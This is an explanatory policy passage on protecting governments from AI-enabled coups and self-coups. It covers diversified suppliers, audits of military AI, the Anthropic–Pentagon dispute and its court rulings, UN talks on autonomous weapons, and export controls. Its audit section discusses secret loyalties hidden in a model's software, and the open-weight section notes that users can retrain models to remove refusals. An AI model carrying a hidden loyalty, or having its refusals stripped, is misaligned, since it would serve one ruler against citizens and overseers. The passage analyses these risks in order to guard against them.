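Buying from several independent suppliers limits the damage any one of them can do. If three companies each provide a third of the machines, a secret loyalty in one company's software affects only a third of the force, and the rest might be able to resist. It also prevents any single supplier from disarming the government by withdrawing support. Abiy Ahmed got some of this protection in Ethiopia, but a poorer state might not be able to buy from even two suppliers.

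Having several suppliers protects a government from its suppliers, but it also makes it easier for a ruler to avoid a supplier's restrictions, which leaves citizens less protected.

Outside audits are meant to find secret loyalties in military AI before it enters service. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it, because questioning the model may not be enough, as Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest. It also recommends security strong enough to stop a company's own executives from tampering with a model.

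A fragile state would have to hire foreign auditors, and a supplier in another country might refuse to show them its training data. The audit would also have to continue after delivery, since an update could add a loyalty that the first version lacked. A ruler who wants machines that serve him personally also has little reason to let auditors report this.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

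Suppliers can also write limits into their contracts. The most important test of this so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two bans.

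Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal autonomous weapons. It also said that AI enabled surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Two civil-liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), supported the point about surveillance in a court brief, arguing that existing law doesn't adequately protect people from AI tools applied to agencies' huge datasets.

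Defense Department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in AI weapons without human involvement, or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The argument was therefore mostly about who should decide on such uses. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it, and gave the company three days to agree.

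Hegseth threatened either to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

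### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She struck down the designation under one law and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, but added that the department was free to choose another vendor.

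In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on, because it did not want judges managing how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict", as MeriTalk reported. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

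*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the majority held that a supplier can be a security risk even if its motives are good. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant the law to cover deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

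On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Until a court rules otherwise, only one of the two designations stands. The department has been replacing Claude regardless. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

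### How much a contract can prevent

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model that the military had already installed. The department first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. It later dropped that claim and argued that the company might tamper with a future version. The appeals court accepted that this was a risk, because the military needs new versions to keep up.

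Forethought prefers terms that the technology itself enforces, because a leader acting alone can't remove them. But such terms would have given the Pentagon a stronger reason to object. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). This objection is serious, because a system that could refuse an unlawful order might also refuse a lawful one, and an elected president who depended on it during a coup could lose his office.

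Anthropic's two limits would also have restricted only some of the means of carrying out a coup. A leader could stage a self-coup with human soldiers or remotely piloted drones, which the ban on autonomous warfare would not cover. The surveillance limit protected Americans, so a similar clause in an export contract would have to explicitly protect the buying country's citizens.

Anthropic was able to sue, and it won one of its cases. A company in a fragile state might find no judge willing to rule against the president. A foreign company would be safer because it could refuse to sell, but it would have more trouble learning how the buyer used its product.

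A supplier can keep its AI out of effective autonomous weapons by offering it only over the internet, because these weapons generally work without a data link and need their software on board. Once the supplier agrees to put the software on board, it loses most of its ability to see or stop what the weapon does. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons, discussed this problem with Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.

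### American policy and the UN talks

US policy allows autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets out how the military should develop and field them. Horowitz told Schneider that human responsibility for the use of force comes mostly from other rules, especially the laws of war and the Pentagon's legal guidance. He has little fear that the US military will use unreliable drone swarms, because commanders want weapons that work. He worries more about senior leaders who trust AI advice too much. His argument assumes that the Pentagon follows the law, but someone planning a coup intends to break it.

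A treaty could set a common standard, but the latest attempt produced no commitment to binding rules. After a week of UN-backed talks in Geneva, countries agreed on 21 November 2026 only to work on a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

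Even a strong treaty would offer only partial protection. If it required a human to control each attack, a president could comply by giving the controls to his son. The requirement would still help a little, because sons sometimes refuse orders, and it would prohibit a fully automated force that needs nobody's consent. But it might not cover a coup that ends within a day, because the laws of war apply to armed conflict and such a short coup may not count as one.

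### Suppliers with other terms

Turkey and Russia have each armed or defended rulers who took power in coups, and China sells surveillance systems to many autocracies. The United Arab Emirates stopped its strikes in Ethiopia, but under American pressure. These suppliers can impose limits, but they have usually done so for their own foreign-policy reasons.

A safeguard that depends on one company's refusal is weaker when a ruler can go to other suppliers. Suppose he approaches four, each with a 70 per cent chance of refusing to build machines that obey only him. If they decide independently, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one will agree, and he needs only one. That supplier's machines may be worse or more expensive, but they only have to be good enough to frighten his own army.

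Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run on their own computers, are harder still to control. Their developers may publish a licence that forbids certain uses, but they can't see who breaks it or take the model back. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. A government could use such a model to sort officers' messages for signs of disloyalty without any supplier knowing. Open-weight models do less to help a ruler build a robot army, because he still has to buy weapons, spare parts and working communications. Limits on equipment will therefore probably last longer than limits on software.

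### Soldiers who can refuse, and governments worth protecting

The hardest problem in designing these safeguards is that any that protect an elected government from its army also protect a dictator from his, and may protect him from everyone else.

The argument for leaving soldiers able to refuse orders is that machines and courts may be unable to replace them as a restraint. Tunisia's army stood aside in 2011 without needing a legal ruling. Soldiers can respond to situations that the rules didn't anticipate, and they have to live among the people they are told to shoot. In a country without honest courts or elections, their refusal may be the only remaining check.

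But soldiers who can refuse an order can also overthrow the person who gave it, as Niger's presidential guard did to an elected president in 2023. When a few hundred armed men bring down an elected government, voters have no say. Those who want to protect incumbents can also point to Benin, where the president survived a coup attempt in December 2025 with help from neighbouring Nigeria.

Some invented numbers show where the two arguments conflict. Suppose that each year an elected government has a 2 per cent chance of losing power in a coup and a 1 per cent chance of a successful self-coup by its president. The table shows what happens if loyal machines cut the coup risk to 0.5 per cent but raise the self-coup risk.

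| Security force | Yearly risk of a successful coup | Yearly risk of a successful self-coup | Chance that elected rule lasts eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 2% | 1% | 78% |
| Machines, under firm limits | 0.5% | 1.5% | 85% |
| Machines that obey the president | 0.5% | 4% | 69% |

The machines are worth having only if they raise the risk of a self-coup by less than 1.5 percentage points. Nobody knows the real figures, but the third row seems more realistic for a state with weak courts, because machines that obey one person remove most of the people who could stop him. If a dictator already rules, there is no elected government to protect, and the machines mainly make him harder to oust.

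One compromise would be to limit machines to guarding the gates of parliament, the palace and the state broadcaster, with no means of moving into the streets. Soldiers would do everything else. This would slow down a column of troops without giving the president a force to use against protesters. It would not have protected President Bazoum of Niger, whose own guards were already inside the palace. A ruler could also use the same machines to keep members of parliament out of the building.

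A president's authority to command military AI could also expire at the end of the presidential term unless an election body renewed it. A president who cancelled an election would then lose command of these systems. In many fragile states, though, the president chooses the members of that body, so they might renew the authority anyway.

Forethought suggests that even powerful leaders should support such protections, because they can't be sure who would benefit from a coup. A president who already controls military AI has less reason to agree. The best time to set limits may be before a state first buys these systems, or just after a change of government, when politicians can still imagine being on the losing side of a coup.

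### What neighbours and exporters can add

Regional organisations can help determine who lawfully governs when national courts cannot. The African Union suspends member states after coups. Its charter on democracy also condemns constitutional changes that prevent a democratic transfer of power, so it formally covers some self-coups. But the organisation has acted far more readily against soldiers than against presidents who extend their own rule. Member governments make its decisions, and few presidents want a precedent that could be used against them.

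A supplier's contract could require it to stop deliveries, repairs and updates whenever the African Union suspended the buyer. The supplier would not have to judge the case itself, and plotters would know in advance that they would lose its support. A suspension takes days, so it would come too late to stop the takeover. But without repairs, a junta that relied on robots would run short of working ones sooner.

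The same clause could hurt an elected government if the organisation made a mistake or acted for political reasons. It would also have little effect on Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025 and have found partners that don't care about suspensions.

Export controls work earlier, by stopping a sale. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to consider whether weapons might be used for serious violations of human rights. It doesn't directly cover coups, and of the four suppliers discussed above, only China has joined it fully. Governments could go further on their own and refuse to sell armed drones to any unit that answers to the ruler alone, or require the buyer to accept inspections. They could also restrict parts that only a few countries make, such as advanced chips, which would affect customers of many drone makers.

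Export controls on finished drones are easier to avoid, as Ethiopia showed by buying from three countries. They can also deprive a government of weapons it needs against rebels and push it towards a supplier with fewer conditions. Exporters would do better to distinguish between uses than to refuse all sales. An armed drone based beside the palace could be used to shut down a parliament, but an unarmed surveillance drone watching a border would be of little use for that.
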